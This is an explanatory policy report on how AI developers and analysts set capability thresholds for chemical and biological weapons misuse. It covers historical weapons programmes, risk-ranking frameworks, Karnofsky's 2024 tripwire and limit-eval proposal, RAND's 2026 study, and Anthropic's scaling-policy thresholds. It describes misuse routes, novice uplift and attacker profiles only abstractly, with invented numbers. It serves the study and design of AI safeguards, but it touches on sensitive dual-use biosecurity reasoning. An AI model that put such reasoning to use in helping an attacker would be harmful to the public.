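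Neither kind of evidence settles the matter. Breivik is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and nobody knows how many people failed with the same information. He also built a bomb, which contains nothing alive, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument rests largely on the unpredictability of living organisms, which makes experience with one poor preparation for work with another. The conversations show that models can produce the text, which is important because many people had doubted it, but they don't show that a novice could act on it.

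The Soviet transfer has the opposite weakness. It shows that one set of documents was not enough for one facility, but the staff there had no adviser they could question at any hour. Both sides accept that some tacit knowledge can be made explicit, but they disagree about how much cannot be, and whether a beginner can use the explicit part without the rest.

People with laboratory experience disagree about this as well. Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under supervision. A reader who had worked with some of the materials her essay discusses commented that it exaggerated, and that ordinary undergraduate training covers much of what it presents as rare skill. Olvera doesn't think the barrier is permanent, and even the most sceptical experts she interviewed expected that AI-guided general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make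 such expertise transferable.

On the invented route B, where the group lacks knowledge, a model adds either 810 successes per 1,000 attempts or only 135, depending on which side of this dispute is right. Organisation can matter just as much. Suppose that a group on that route must also hold together and stay undetected, and has a 0.10 chance of doing so. Without the model it succeeds 4.5 times in 1,000 attempts. With a model that supplies nearly all the know-how it succeeds 85.5 times, a gain of 81, which is within the limit of 90 that the developer in the example accepted. For a better-run group with a 0.50 chance, the same model adds 405. A developer who relies on organisation as a barrier is therefore assuming that future groups will be as badly run as Aum.

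### What a few failures can prove

Suppose that ten groups had tried to build some weapon and all had failed. This would not show that the task is nearly impossible, because the true success rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success *p*, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − *p*)^10, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.26.

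| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate compatible with them (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first row is close to the real situation, since Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts three of the five programmes she studied as complete failures. An analyst would need about 300 failures to rule out a success rate above 1 per cent, and far fewer attempts are known.

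Ten failures also do little to distinguish between the estimates that people argue about. Ten attempts would all fail 90 per cent of the time if the true success rate were 1 per cent, and 60 per cent of the time if it were 5 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should then favour the lower one by only 60 to 40. Over 1,000 attempts, however, the higher rate would produce about 40 more successes.

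The calculation assumes that every attempt had the same chance of success, but a cult and a superpower don't. If only two of the ten groups were competent, the record contains just two failures by competent groups, which is compatible with a success rate for such groups as high as 78 per cent. The attempts may not have been independent either, since several programmes shared the faults of secrecy and favouritism.

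The number of attempts is also uncertain. Nobody in authority noticed Aum's biological attacks of 1990. Police collected samples near one of its buildings in 1993, after neighbours complained of a smell, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Apparently nobody had questioned key members in detail about the biological programme before Danzig's team did. Other groups may have failed without anyone finding out, in which case the true success rate is probably lower than the rate among known cases. Twenty hidden failures on top of ten known ones would reduce the upper limit on the success rate from 26 to 9.5 per cent. For states, the known cases may instead understate success, because the most successful covert programmes would remain undiscovered.

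Attacks may also be rare because few people want to carry them out. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that having the skill doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use it. People who do want to cause mass harm may prefer a simpler and more certain method.

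If few people have wanted to use such weapons, that would explain why so many forecasts have been too gloomy. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum's attacks, several senior American figures predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years. But a shortage of intent would also make the lack of attacks weak evidence that they are difficult to carry out. With ten attempts in a generation and a one-in-ten success rate, for example, there would be only about one successful attack.

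Beliefs about how hard a weapon is to make can change a group's intent to make one. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had considered biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to produce, according to the review by Philip Egert in Eden and colleagues. Asahara came to suspect that the same American warnings were a trick to make terrorists waste their time. If AI makes people believe that such weapons have become easy to make, the number of attempts could rise even if the chance of success per attempt does not. The invented example left out this effect because it held the number of attempts fixed.

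### Test the answers or the people

The two sides want AI developers to measure different things. Brent and McKelvey want more comprehensive tests of whether a model can guide a user through each element of a technical project. Developers can run such tests on every new model and automate much of the marking. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), including McKelvey, tested models this way on knowledge questions and on written instructions for common laboratory techniques.

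On this reading, some thresholds may already be close. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a test that OpenAI ran before releasing a model in August 2025. The test covered tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, and the best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. If such questions measure the skill that novices lack, a developer should apply safeguards at about that score.

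Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view implies that the test is misnamed, because a question with an answer key covers only knowledge that somebody has already put into words. A model could answer every question correctly and most of the barrier would remain. She would have researchers observe what scientists can do with AI tools, where they get stuck and how they recover, and would judge the effect on a whole programme instead of one stage. On this view, a threshold would depend on what people achieve in the lab, and a high score on written questions would be a reason to run that experiment. Researchers have since begun running such experiments with novices and harmless tasks.

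A bench test that lasts a few weeks can't show what a determined person would learn in two years, and one with individual volunteers can't measure how well a group would organise itself. Bench tests are also slow, so a developer may have released a stronger model before the results for the previous one are in.

The choice between the two tests matters mainly for models that do well on written questions, since a poor score can support ruling out the capability on either view. Once a model scores near expert level, the developer must decide whether to treat the score as crossing the threshold, and accept restrictions that may prove unnecessary, or wait for a laboratory trial and rely on the difficulty of hands-on work in the meantime. Analysts have inferred how strong that barrier is from a handful of badly run programmes.

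## How policymakers rank misuse routes: the 2018 National Academies method and its successors

Past programmes are too few to show which misuse routes deserve most attention, so policymakers ask panels of specialists to compare the routes. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published one such comparison, *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, in 2018, and later work on AI still builds on it. According to Lab Online's *Synthetic biology could be misused to create weapons*, the US Department of Defense had asked the Academies for a way to judge how worried to be about advances in synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms).

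### Four factors and a panel's judgement

The panel ranked capabilities, meaning things somebody might do with biotechnology, rather than technologies. The same laboratory tool can serve many purposes, most of them harmless, so ranking tools would be a poor guide to danger. Denton (2018), in *NASEM Report*, considers the choice to rank capabilities perhaps the most influential part of the work. To see where new technology might help an attacker, the panel treated biological engineering as a cycle of designing something, building it, testing it and using the results to improve the design. A new development might speed up one or more phases of the cycle.

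The panel then judged each capability on four factors.

| Factor | Concern is higher when |
|---|---|
| Usability of the technology | the technology is easy to use |
| Usability as a weapon | the product would make an effective weapon |
| Requirements of actors | actors need little expertise and few resources |
| Potential for mitigation | defenders can do little to prevent or limit the harm |

The panel gave each factor a grade such as "medium" or "medium-high". It then ranked the capabilities by relative concern, considering the four grades together without a formula. Denton's account shows that a capability could get only medium grades on two factors and still rank at the top.

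Specialists who judge the factors as a whole, instead of adding up scores, can account for how the factors interact. For example, something that is very easy to make but useless as a weapon is no threat. But an outsider can't tell how much each factor counted, and another panel might combine the same grades differently.

The panel considered only direct threats to human health or to the ability of military personnel to do their work, which excluded attacks on crops and livestock. It also didn't weigh the benefits of the research or compare synthetic biology with other kinds of threat. Because it did neither, a developer setting a capability threshold can tell from the ranking which capabilities are more worrying than others, but not whether any of them is worrying enough to justify restricting a model.

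### How two routes can change places

The panel used no numerical weights, but an invented example shows how much they can matter. Suppose specialists score two routes, D and E, from 1 to 5 on each factor, with 5 the most worrying. D is fairly easy but does limited damage, while E is very hard but would be disastrous. For simplicity, the score for usability as a weapon measures only damage.

| | Route D | Route E |
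|---|---|---|
| Ease of using the technology | 5 | 2 |
| How little actors need | 4 | 1 |
| Damage | 2 | 5 |
| Lack of scope for mitigation | 3 | 3 |
| **Average, all factors weighted equally** | **3.50** | **2.75** |
| **Average, damage 50%, mitigation 25%, the other two 12.5% each** | **2.88** | **3.63** |

With equal weights, D is the greater concern by 0.75 points. If damage counts for half of the total and difficulty for a quarter, E is the greater concern by the same margin. The two routes tie when damage has a weight of 37.5 per cent and mitigation stays at 25 per cent.

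Weighting the four factors equally gives difficulty twice the influence of damage, because two of the factors concern difficulty and only one concerns damage. Two panels could agree on every score in the table and still tell a developer to guard against different routes if they weighted the factors differently.

### Starting from the worst outcome

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, would set priorities by potential damage. They want developers and governments to test models first for abilities that could make it much easier to cause a pandemic in people, a comparable outbreak in animals or plants, or other widespread environmental harm, whether by attack or by accident. There may be little chance of stopping such an event once it has begun.

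Pannu and colleagues also have a practical reason for preferring narrow tests, with firm consequences for the few models that fail them. Nobody can test a model for every biological accident or misdeed to which it might contribute, and trying to prevent them all would hold back too much research and preparedness for natural disease. When they surveyed twelve leading developers in March 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published thresholds for biological risk. The few published studies tested for different dangers and made different assumptions about which ones mattered. Pannu and colleagues thought the usual question, whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning", was ambiguous and left too much out.

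Like the 2018 panel, they prefer assessing capabilities to listing dangerous pathogens. A list gives everyone a clear rule but can make people less watchful for dangers that aren't on it. They take their starting categories from American rules for overseeing risky life-science research, because scientists and officials had already spent years working out which kinds of experiment could do the most harm.

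The difficulty of a task matters again when evaluators decide how much a model must help before its help counts. Pannu and colleagues concede that this is hard to quantify. They ultimately ask whether the model meaningfully increases the number of bad actors who could cause such harm, which depends on how many could already do it.

### Frequent harm and rare disasters

To compare the two approaches, suppose an attempt on route D has a 1 in 10 chance of success and a success kills 100 people. An attempt on route E has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success and a success kills 10 million. The expected number of deaths per attempt is 10 for D and 100 for E.

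In 1,000 attempts on each route, D would succeed about 100 times and kill about 10,000 people. E would probably never succeed, since the chance of even one success is about 1 per cent. Ranking by ease directs attention to the harm that is likely to happen soon. People can also check the ranking, because attempts on easy routes leave a record. A developer who tested only for pandemic-scale abilities would do nothing about D or an attack like Aum Shinrikyo's in Tokyo.

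The case for ranking by severity rests on the other 99 per cent. An official who judged E by its record would almost always see 1,000 failures and might conclude that the route was safe, until the first success killed 10 million people. A model's help can also add far more expected deaths on E than on D. Multiplying the chance of success on E by ten, to 1 in 10,000, would add 900 expected deaths per attempt, while raising the chance on D from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 would add only 40.

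But all of this depends on a very small probability that nobody can measure. If the true chance of success on E were 1 in 10 million, the expected toll without the model would be 1 death per attempt, and the same tenfold increase would add only 9. D would then be the greater concern on both counts. Telling these two probabilities apart would take far more attempts than anyone will observe, so a panel that ranks by severity has to accept that its top priority may pose hardly any danger. That is easier to accept if guarding against E imposes little burden, which is why Pannu and colleagues insist on narrow tests.

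Policymakers can combine the two approaches by setting a minimum level of damage and ranking only the routes above it by how easy they are. Anyone who relies on a ranking also assumes that attackers won't switch to a route further down the list.

### What stops an individual, a group or a state

RAND's August study (2026) also starts from severity. It covers only events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which had about 7 million confirmed deaths, as its lead author Steph Guerra noted in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). Measured in deaths, the minimum would be about 70 million. She doesn't find events of this size hard to imagine, because the 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people.

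Within that scope, the RAND team looked at who might attempt the routes instead of ranking them. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, the team assessed what different actors could do at each stage, from the first idea to a finished weapon, and where countermeasures would slow them. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that the team used six profiles, ranging from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and life-science research is close to America's.

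The study proposes nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and a fourth expands the screening of materials and the customers who order them. These four are most useful against a lone individual, who has few other ways to get what an attack requires. States and well-funded groups may not need what access controls withhold. To deter them, RAND proposes early warning, attribution and a rapid response to outbreaks, three measures that make an attack less rewarding or more likely to be traced. The last two measures, monitoring how people use AI models and sharing warning signs between companies and governments, are meant to detect misuse.

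According to ScholarPeer, some actors, such as ideologically driven groups, are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. A group with both money and a fanatical ideology might be hard to stop by either means. Aum Shinrikyo was close to this description, yet its fear of the police shows that the risk of getting caught can matter even to a doomsday cult. Detection is especially important for such groups. A single order or conversation may look innocent, and only someone who sees several of them together would notice a pattern, which no single company is in a position to do.

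The 2018 panel treated the potential for mitigation as one of four properties of a capability, but RAND's work suggests that it depends at least as much on the actor as on the capability. A screening measure might stop nearly every individual who tries a given route but hardly any state, and a single grade for mitigation would hide that difference.

The right response when a model crosses a threshold depends on whose misuse the threshold covers. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra says that safeguards on a model might stop a lone actor but won't by themselves slow a state with a sophisticated weapons programme. A company that sets a threshold for novices can respond to a crossing largely with its own safeguards. If it also sets one for state programmes, as Anthropic did in 2025, an adequate response includes much that companies don't do, such as running disease surveillance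 and attributing attacks to governments.

The hardest of the nine measures would take more than four years to build, according to ScholarPeer, and RAND warns that several would lose their effect if the United States acted alone. If governments started only after a model had crossed a threshold, the defences would arrive years late. Guerra told Axios, for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", which would leave some time. But starting early means imposing restrictions before anyone knows whether they are necessary, and limits on openly available biological data could slow medical research. Guerra would limit any slowdown with tiers of access, so that legitimate scientists could still use the most sensitive data.

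### How rankings age

A ranking by ease describes the technology of its time. The 2018 panel was mainly concerned with the present and the near future, and it warned that some misuses that seemed implausible then could become achievable. It identified the barriers that held capabilities back, along with technological developments to monitor because they might lower those barriers. A later reader could check whether a development had arrived and, if it had, reconsider the ranking.

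In 2024 Pannu and colleagues did something similar for AI, matching barriers that the panel had named with current or future AI abilities that might reduce them. They cautioned that the original report predates recent advances and can't cover every way AI might help.

In the invented example, suppose that new tools raise route E's two scores for ease from 2 and 1 to 4 and 3. Its equally weighted average rises from 2.75 to 3.75, and it overtakes D even though the weights haven't changed. If every route became easier by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, so it would be harder to notice that all the routes had become more dangerous. A capability threshold needs an absolute level of difficulty, which a relative ranking can't supply.

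Del Castello and Willis (2025), in *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion on Malicious Biological Agent*, tried to make such changes measurable. For RAND, they asked experts how mature eight disruptive technologies were and would soon become, and used the answers to estimate how far barriers were falling for nonstate attackers. They designed the method to be repeatable, so analysts could ask experts the same questions every year and see whether the barriers had fallen, provided that the answers hadn't changed merely because the panel had. Del Castello and Willis themselves recommend consulting a broader variety of experts.

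The National Academies returned to the subject in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), which examined the uplift from AI-enabled biological tools and called it "∆AI". Uplift is closer to what a threshold requires than the overall concern that the 2018 panel ranked. The new study's remit covered only transmissible threats that could cause epidemics or pandemics, so it also put severity first. The committee didn't present its work as a formal risk assessment, which would have to consider intent as well as technical ability, and it suggested using the 2018 framework to put its findings in context. According to the blog post *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), the committee also preferred conditional rules to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical dangers.

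Estimates of severity can go out of date too, since AI might help someone design a weapon more harmful than anything found in nature. Pannu and colleagues conclude that developers and policymakers must regularly update their thresholds as model test results come in. But a company that can revise its thresholds whenever it likes can also raise them just before a profitable model would cross one. The 2018 panel's watch list suggests a partial remedy, where the company names in advance the developments that would lead it to reconsider its thresholds.

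## A 2024 proposal: the easiest weapon above a damage floor

Even a perfect ranking of misuse routes would not settle how capable a model must be before it needs safeguards. The first companies to set capability thresholds published them without explaining how they had chosen them. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, proposed a rule that outsiders could inspect. The rule selects one of the easiest weapons to make among those that would do at least a certain amount of damage, and sets the threshold at the point where a model could guide a novice through making it.

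The rule is spread over two papers. The Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments, published in September 2024, has most of the numbers in its footnotes. In December, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, added criteria for choosing thresholds, which he calls tripwires, and proposed six. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and the rest concern cyberattacks, persuasion and the automation of AI research.

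### Five criteria and two damage figures

Karnofsky wanted each threshold to meet five criteria:

1. There is a plausible account of how a widely deployed model with this ability, and without special safeguards, would add to the risks society already faces.
2. Reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards.
3. Without those safeguards, the potential damage is very high.
4. The description of the ability is specific enough to guide the design of a limit eval.
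5. A model might gain the ability relatively soon.

The second criterion leaves out dangers that are easy to remove, because a developer can remove them as soon as they seem plausible, without a conditional promise. To meet the fifth criterion, Karnofsky mostly considered abilities that some people already have, and imagined a model using them as a remote worker would, by talking, planning, writing code and searching the internet. His weapons thresholds therefore concern a model that advises someone else, who has to do the laboratory work.

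For the third criterion he looked for threats with a "nontrivial likelihood" of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, a "substantial likelihood" of one costing more than $10 billion, or both. He put no numbers on either likelihood. If "nontrivial" meant 1 per cent and "substantial" meant 10 per cent, the expected damage would be at least $1 billion in either case. In principle, he wrote, safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the benefits people lose when a model is delayed or restricted. A safeguard that removed 80 per cent of a $1 billion expected loss would be worth up to $800 million.

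Karnofsky cites an estimate that NotPetya, a 2017 ransomware attack, did $10 billion in damage, equal to his lower figure. The primer cites an estimate that COVID-19 had cost $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024, 138 times his higher figure.

The damage also has to stay high after society has had time to respond. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that is very useful for fraud. The first incidents might lead banks to invest in better detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, before losses became very large. Society has less chance to adapt in this way to a weapon of mass destruction, because the first successful attack may already be catastrophic.

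### What the weapons threshold specifies

Karnofsky's threshold for basic chemical and biological weapons describes an actor with a college education but no deep expertise or experience in the field. The primer suggests that this person might have $50,000 and six months. To meet the threshold, a model has to advise the actor interactively, as effectively as a human expert would, and the advice has to give the actor a substantial chance, "for instance, greater than 10 percent", of producing and releasing a weapon that could be catastrophically damaging.

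If ten such people each made one independent attempt with the threshold 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 65 per cent.

Company policies of the time described similar actors in vaguer terms. OpenAI's threshold referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" for anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory biology course, which is slightly more knowledge than Karnofsky assumed. Google DeepMind's referred to "significantly enabling" a non-expert. Suppose 4 of 50 novices in a trial succeeded with a model's help and none succeeded without it. That 8 per cent success rate is just below Karnofsky's example figure, and anyone who thinks his figure is too high can argue for 5 per cent instead. Under the companies' wording, two evaluators could accept the same result and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the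 threshold.

The threshold also depends on conditions outside the model. Karnofsky assumes that expertise is what such an actor lacks, as on the invented route B. He acknowledges that tighter control of key materials and technologies might reduce the risk even if models gave expert advice. The December wording narrows the scope from CBRN weapons in general, which the September wording covered, to chemical and biological weapons.

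### Why the easiest one counts

According to a footnote in the primer, evaluators should design a test with a weapon in mind that is among the easiest to produce and deploy of those whose potential damage exceeds the damage floor. The reasoning is that a model becomes dangerous as soon as it brings any one catastrophic weapon within a novice's reach, and a test based on a harder weapon would miss that moment.

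For each route, let *D* be the damage from a success, and let *h* be the level of help that would give the actor a 10 per cent chance of success. If the damage floor is *F*, the threshold is the smallest *h* among routes with *D* ≥ *F*. Three invented routes show how the floor affects the threshold.

| Route | Damage from one success | Help needed, on a scale from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| P | $2 billion | 20 |
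| Q | $15 billion | 45 |
| R | $200 billion | 60 |

With a floor of $10 billion, P drops out and the threshold is 45. With a floor of $100 billion, only R is left and the threshold is 60. Raising the floor never lowers the threshold, because it can only remove routes from the comparison.

The primer doesn't set a floor, and Karnofsky comes closest to doing so with his two damage figures. Others have chosen very different levels. METR's template for company policies suggests defining catastrophic risks as those that could cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage, which would bring in route P and lower the threshold to 20. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) counts only those that could have consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, which would exclude all three routes. Weapons specialists can't settle which floor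 is right, because that depends on how much damage people think justifies costly safeguards. For that reason, Karnofsky wants the public to have a say.

The rule has to mean the easiest weapon that is above the damage floor and that the actor could not make without AI. Otherwise, the search might end at a weapon that novices can already make without AI, and a threshold there would achieve little, as on the invented route A. Karnofsky's first criterion excludes such cases by requiring that the model add to existing risks, and the control group in his ideal experiment also excludes them.

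### The limit eval and its proxy task

The rule also requires a second judgement of difficulty, because testing it takes a harmless proxy task that is as hard as making the weapon. In the limit eval that Karnofsky describes, the model guides amateurs through such a task from start to finish. They might do laboratory work that resembles different parts of the real work, particularly the hardest parts, but is changed to be safe and take less time.

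Someone should be able, in principle, to run and use the test within a year or so. A model that passed might still be harmless in practice, since helping a volunteer in a controlled test differs from helping an attacker. But no further practical test could show this, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has crossed the threshold, and act accordingly.

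Evaluators can derive tests that take less work to run from a limit eval. If novices can't complete the proxy task unless their adviser can diagnose a certain kind of mistake, evaluators can test the model on that diagnosis alone. A model that fails this test would probably fail the limit eval too. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes a related approach, using abilities that come before a threshold to make the threshold easier to apply.

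A model's failure on even the hardest test is only limited evidence that it lacks a capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish an upper bound on what a model can do, because further training, better tools or new ways of interacting with it may let it succeed at tasks it previously failed. The problem is smaller for misuse than for AI systems that act on their own, since evaluators need to consider only what people can get out of the model. The primer accepts that evaluators will probably never be able to rule out a capability completely, and recommends giving experienced researchers the time and resources to get the best performance they can. It also describes the opposite error, in which a model does well because it has memorised similar tasks and would do worse on a new one.

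### When the estimates are wrong

The rule compares difficulty twice, first between weapons and then between the chosen weapon and a harmless task. Suppose the damage floor is $10 billion, so the correct threshold in the example is route Q's level of 45. The table shows the results of different mistakes, assuming the test otherwise reproduces the difficulty of the route it is based on.

| Mistake | Level at which a model passes the test | Result |
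|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | Safeguards come on time |
| Specialists overestimate Q's difficulty and choose R | 60 | Models between 45 and 60 lack safeguards |
| Specialists underestimate R's difficulty and choose R | 60 | Models between 45 and 60 lack safeguards |
| Specialists overestimate P's damage and choose P | 20 | Models between 20 and 45 have unnecessary safeguards |
| Specialists choose Q, but the proxy task is harder than Q | 55 | Models between 45 and 55 lack safeguards |
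| Specialists choose Q, but the proxy task is easier than Q | 35 | Models between 35 and 45 have unnecessary safeguards |

If specialists choose a route above the floor that isn't the easiest, the test will be too hard and safeguards will come too late. This happens whether they overestimated the difficulty of the easiest route or underestimated the difficulty of the one they chose. Safeguards come too early only if the chosen route actually falls below the floor or the proxy task is too easy. A developer who is unsure of the ranking could therefore base tests on several candidate routes and act when a model first passes any of them. That would take more work, and it would still miss a route that no specialist had thought of.

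A large enough mistake about how hard Q is could remove the threshold altogether. If specialists thought novices could already do Q without help, they would conclude that a model added nothing. If they thought Q was so hard that no model could help a novice with it for decades, Q would fail the fifth criterion. In both cases, nobody would design a test for Q.

Proxy tasks also have to be hard for the same reasons as the real work. Novices might fail at both equally often, but fail at the proxy mainly because it is tedious and at the real work because they don't understand what went wrong. A model that explains things well would then look less useful in the trial than it would be to an attacker. Shortening the task, as Karnofsky suggests, makes the model look more useful than it is if part of the real difficulty is keeping a project going for six months.

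Small errors compound when a trial tests each stage of the work separately. Suppose the real work has four independent stages, and a novice using the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing each. The chance of completing all four is about 6 per cent, below Karnofsky's example threshold of 10 per cent. If the proxy tasks are slightly too easy and novices succeed at each stage 60 per cent of the time, the estimated chance of completing all four rises to 13 per cent, and the model appears to have crossed the threshold.

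### Human experts in place of the model

The proposal rests on the assumption that a novice could complete the work with remote advice from an expert. Researchers can test this before any model is good enough to give such advice. The primer describes an experiment in which a human expert stands in for a future AI model. One group of novices works on the proxy task and can message an expert through a service such as Slack, while a control group works without an expert.

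This bears directly on the dispute over tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of the Soviet transfer, where staff with full instructions failed until colleagues came to work beside them, suggests that the advised group would do little better than the control group, while Brent and McKelvey's view suggests it would do much better. If advice from human experts by chat made no difference, there would be little reason to set a threshold at expert-level advice, and developers would need another explanation of how models could be dangerous.

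If the experts did help, their effect would be a benchmark for models. Suppose 2 per cent of the control group completed the task and 20 per cent of the advised group did. A model that raised the rate to 8 per cent would provide a third of the experts' uplift. A model could also exceed the experts' uplift, because it can answer at any hour and may come to know more than any one adviser.

The experiment could also show which steps are hardest and when advice makes the most difference. Evaluators could turn the participants' conversations with the expert into quick automated tests. For example, if a participant had sent a photograph of work in progress and asked what was wrong, evaluators could give a model the same photograph and compare its diagnosis with the expert's. However, a record of where novices got stuck would be an information hazard if the task closely resembled the dangerous one.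 According to the primer, some experiments like this were under way in 2024, but their details could not be shared publicly.

All of this still depends on the proxy task being about as hard as the real work. If it is much easier, experts will appear to help novices do something that the novices could not actually do. An experiment without AI also provides no direct evidence about any particular model, so researchers have run trials with models too.

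### From a sketch to company policy

Karnofsky called his proposal a sketch and expected further analysis to remove some thresholds or add others. He had talked to company teams, the American and British AI safety institutes and specialists in the relevant fields, then made rough estimates of the damage from each threat with and without strong safeguards. The December paper gives only brief reasons why very high damage is plausible and doesn't work through the counterarguments. No in-depth public report yet existed on any of the analyses behind the thresholds. Readers can therefore examine the rule and its example figures, but not the estimates behind his belief that chemical and biological weapons meet the third criterion.

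He defended publishing at this stage by saying that companies weren't waiting for thorough research before building more capable models. In an essay published six days after the sketch, Karnofsky (2024) argued that releasing risk policies early and improving them repeatedly may be the best way to reduce risk fast enough.

Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 on the ideas behind the company policies, and he privately encouraged companies to adopt them. Because his proposal and those policies partly share an origin, the overlap between them is weak evidence that either is right. The December paper discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He joined Anthropic himself in January 2025. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky advocated the company's 2026 move away from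 specific commitments and now considers the earlier strategy a mistake.

Parts of Karnofsky's 2024 proposal resemble Anthropic's current policy. The company's threshold for known kinds of weapons specifies the actor as people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Its threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts, and sets an explicit damage floor at the scale of COVID-19. Karnofsky had proposed a second weapons threshold for models that would let moderately resourced state programmes match what a well-resourced team of top experts could do in 2023. Anthropic also uses 2023 as its reference year for novel weapons, and considers whether a team with millions of dollars could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

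The policy doesn't specify a limit eval, a success rate like Karnofsky's 10 per cent, or a budget and time limit for the novice. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. The company acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment. Karnofsky proposed limit evals partly to reduce that room for interpretation, by making developers describe the decisive test before they had a model that might pass it.

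## Anthropic's thresholds in use, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has changed the wording of its weapons thresholds while applying them to increasingly capable models. In May 2025 it gave a model stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that the model was below a threshold. In 2026 it judged that a newer model was probably above the equivalent threshold but below a higher one.

### The wording in 2025

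Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the lower threshold CBRN-3. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. According to an appendix, evaluators compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against a baseline of what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. The attackers have funding and up to a year, twice as long as Karnofsky allowed his novice, but no specialist expertise at the start.

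Anthropic added the upper threshold, CBRN-4, in March 2025 to cover state programmes. A model reaches this threshold if it can raise a team with the skills of "entry-level PhD biologists" to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team.

The main text and the appendix define CBRN-3 slightly differently. The main text refers to helping people create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them, while the appendix refers to obtaining, producing *or* deploying them. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing one stage from 10 to 90 per cent, but 999 in 1,000 novices still fail the next stage. The model then adds less than one overall success per 1,000 attempts. It would cross the threshold on a strict reading of the appendix, but arguably not of the main text.

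Anthropic acknowledged in footnotes that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and that the comparison with 2023 was hard to make in practice. It kept a confidential list of capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, rather than setting a number, and planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Outsiders can examine only the published sentence, though the list is probably closer to the threshold Anthropic uses in practice.

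### A case for safety instead of a named test

The first version of the policy specified tests in advance. In October 2024, two months before Karnofsky published his sketch, Anthropic dropped them and instead required itself to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It argued that predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

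The company also dropped its fixed buffer between the models it tested and the threshold, because the science of evaluation couldn't support a precise figure. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that the tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish that buffer, and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model.

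Under version 2.2, the case that a model hasn't crossed a threshold has four parts. Anthropic has to identify the most likely and most damaging misuse routes, including their bottlenecks, and run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. It also has to show that researchers with an attacker's resources can't get useful results from a version of the model that hasn't had safety training. Finally, it makes an informal forecast of how much the results will improve before the next round of tests. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the case is good enough. If it isn't, Anthropic acts as though the model had crossed the threshold.

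This procedure lets the company respond to new evidence in a way that a fixed test doesn't. But it also means the company designs the test, chooses the cut-off and judges the result, possibly within a few weeks. If evaluators adjusted a cut-off after seeing how a model was doing, outsiders would have no earlier document to compare it with.

### Why Opus 4 got stronger safeguards

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 all its models operated under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse harmful requests and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 adds stronger protection against misuse and weight theft. Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3.

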